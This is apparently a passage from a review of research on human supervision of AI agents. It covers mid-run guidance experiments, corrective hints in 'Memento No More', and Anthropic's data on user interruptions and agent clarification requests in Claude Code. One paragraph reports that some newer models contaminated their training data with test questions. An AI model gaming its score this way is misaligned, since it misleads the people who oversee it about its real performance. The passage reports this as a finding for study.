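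The person's authority may have mattered more than their insight. In related runs, a second AI agent evaluated the work and made suggestions. The main agent adopted all 22 suggestions for improving its current method and none of the 21 for changing strategy. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews, which was much the same change that later worked when a person ordered it. The experiments did not test whether the agent would have obeyed an order from the evaluator.

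Lim and colleagues chose the restart points and the alternatives after the runs had finished, which a supervisor can't do during a run. The GSM8K run was also unusually poor. Three other runs with the same set-up and no human guidance averaged 77.3%, while the guided run reached only 65.2%. On HumanEval, the guided result only matched the average of the unguided runs. The instruction seems to have helped weak runs recover, so a supervisor of several simultaneous runs may do better to compare their scores and look first at the ones falling behind.

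The two experiments don't show that guidance given halfway through is generally better than guidance at the start. The early-review results cover only AIME, and neither experiment measured the person's time. On GSM8K, the restart point came right after the first training attempt, so "halfway" was still fairly early. The advantage may come from having seen one result. Switching methods can also make results worse. In one recorded run, an agent changed its training method and its score on an outside measure fell from 0.539 to 0.478.

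All the guided runs used Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, either gave very different results from run to run or contaminated the training data, for example with test questions. So anyone supervising such a run has to check how the agent got its score as well as whether the score has stopped rising.

### One hint for every repeat of a mistake

An instruction given mid-run helps only that run. *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to make human advice last longer. A person reviews failed runs, describes a kind of mistake and writes a hint for avoiding it. An automated reviewer, usually a language model, then searches past runs for steps where the agent made that mistake.

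For example, when asked for the institutions behind a research paper, one agent listed some of them twice. The hint was to remove duplicates. The program inserts the hint at each such step, and the agent produces a better action. Training then teaches the agent to act that way without the hint. As in DAgger, the corrections apply to situations the agent itself got into, but the person doesn't have to correct each one.

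The agent used Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The tests were ToolQA, where it answers questions by searching databases, and OfficeBench, where it handles tasks in programs such as email and spreadsheets. The agent had learned from general instructions before the corrective hints.

| | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective hints over two rounds | 36 | 24 |
| Steps to which the reviewer applied them | 167 | 96 |
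| Success before corrective hints | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| After one round | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| After two rounds | 97.9% | 90.3% |

Hints covered four or five steps on average, and the ToolQA hints removed about three-quarters of the remaining errors. They helped less in a separate test on question types that the agent hadn't trained on, where success rose from 79.7% to 85.8% after the first round of hints and to only 86.4% after the second. A hint is therefore most useful when the same mistake is likely to happen again.

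The 60 hints were only part of the human work. People also had to write the general instructions, read failed runs and describe each mistake well enough for the reviewer to find it. The researchers did this themselves and did not report how long it took. They also did not compare giving hints with spending the same amount of time correcting individual steps.

### When users interrupt and when the agent asks

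In everyday use, either the user or the agent can stop the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often each does so in Claude Code, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, users interrupted more often as tasks got harder, and the agent's requests for clarification increased even faster. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

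Users interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. Those with around 10 sessions interrupted in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in a larger share of sessions, rising from roughly 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they have less reason to interrupt. The comparison between users' interruptions and the agent's questions covers only task difficulty, so it doesn't show whether the agent also asks experienced users more often.

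The agent and its users also stopped work for different reasons. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 12% of its stops were to get a password or other access. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone, so many interruptions were not responses to a mistake.

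Counting how often the agent stops to ask and how often people interrupt it doesn't show who chose better moments. Suppose the agent asks ten questions and two of the answers change the result, while the user interrupts four times and three of the interruptions change it. The user chose better moments, but the counts would be the same if the agent had. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong times, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

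The counts also leave out cases where someone should have stopped the work but nobody did. The two kinds of stop affect each other, since a user doesn't need to interrupt an agent that has just asked the right question. Experienced users may interrupt more because they have better judgement, take on harder tasks or no longer approve each action. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while success on the hardest tasks doubled, but the product and its users were also changing during those months.

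For a fair comparison, researchers would save the state of each run when the agent asks for help, when the user interrupts and at some random moments, then continue the run from each saved state both with and without help. Restarting runs, as Lim and colleagues did, makes this possible. Researchers would also need to count the time users spent watching.
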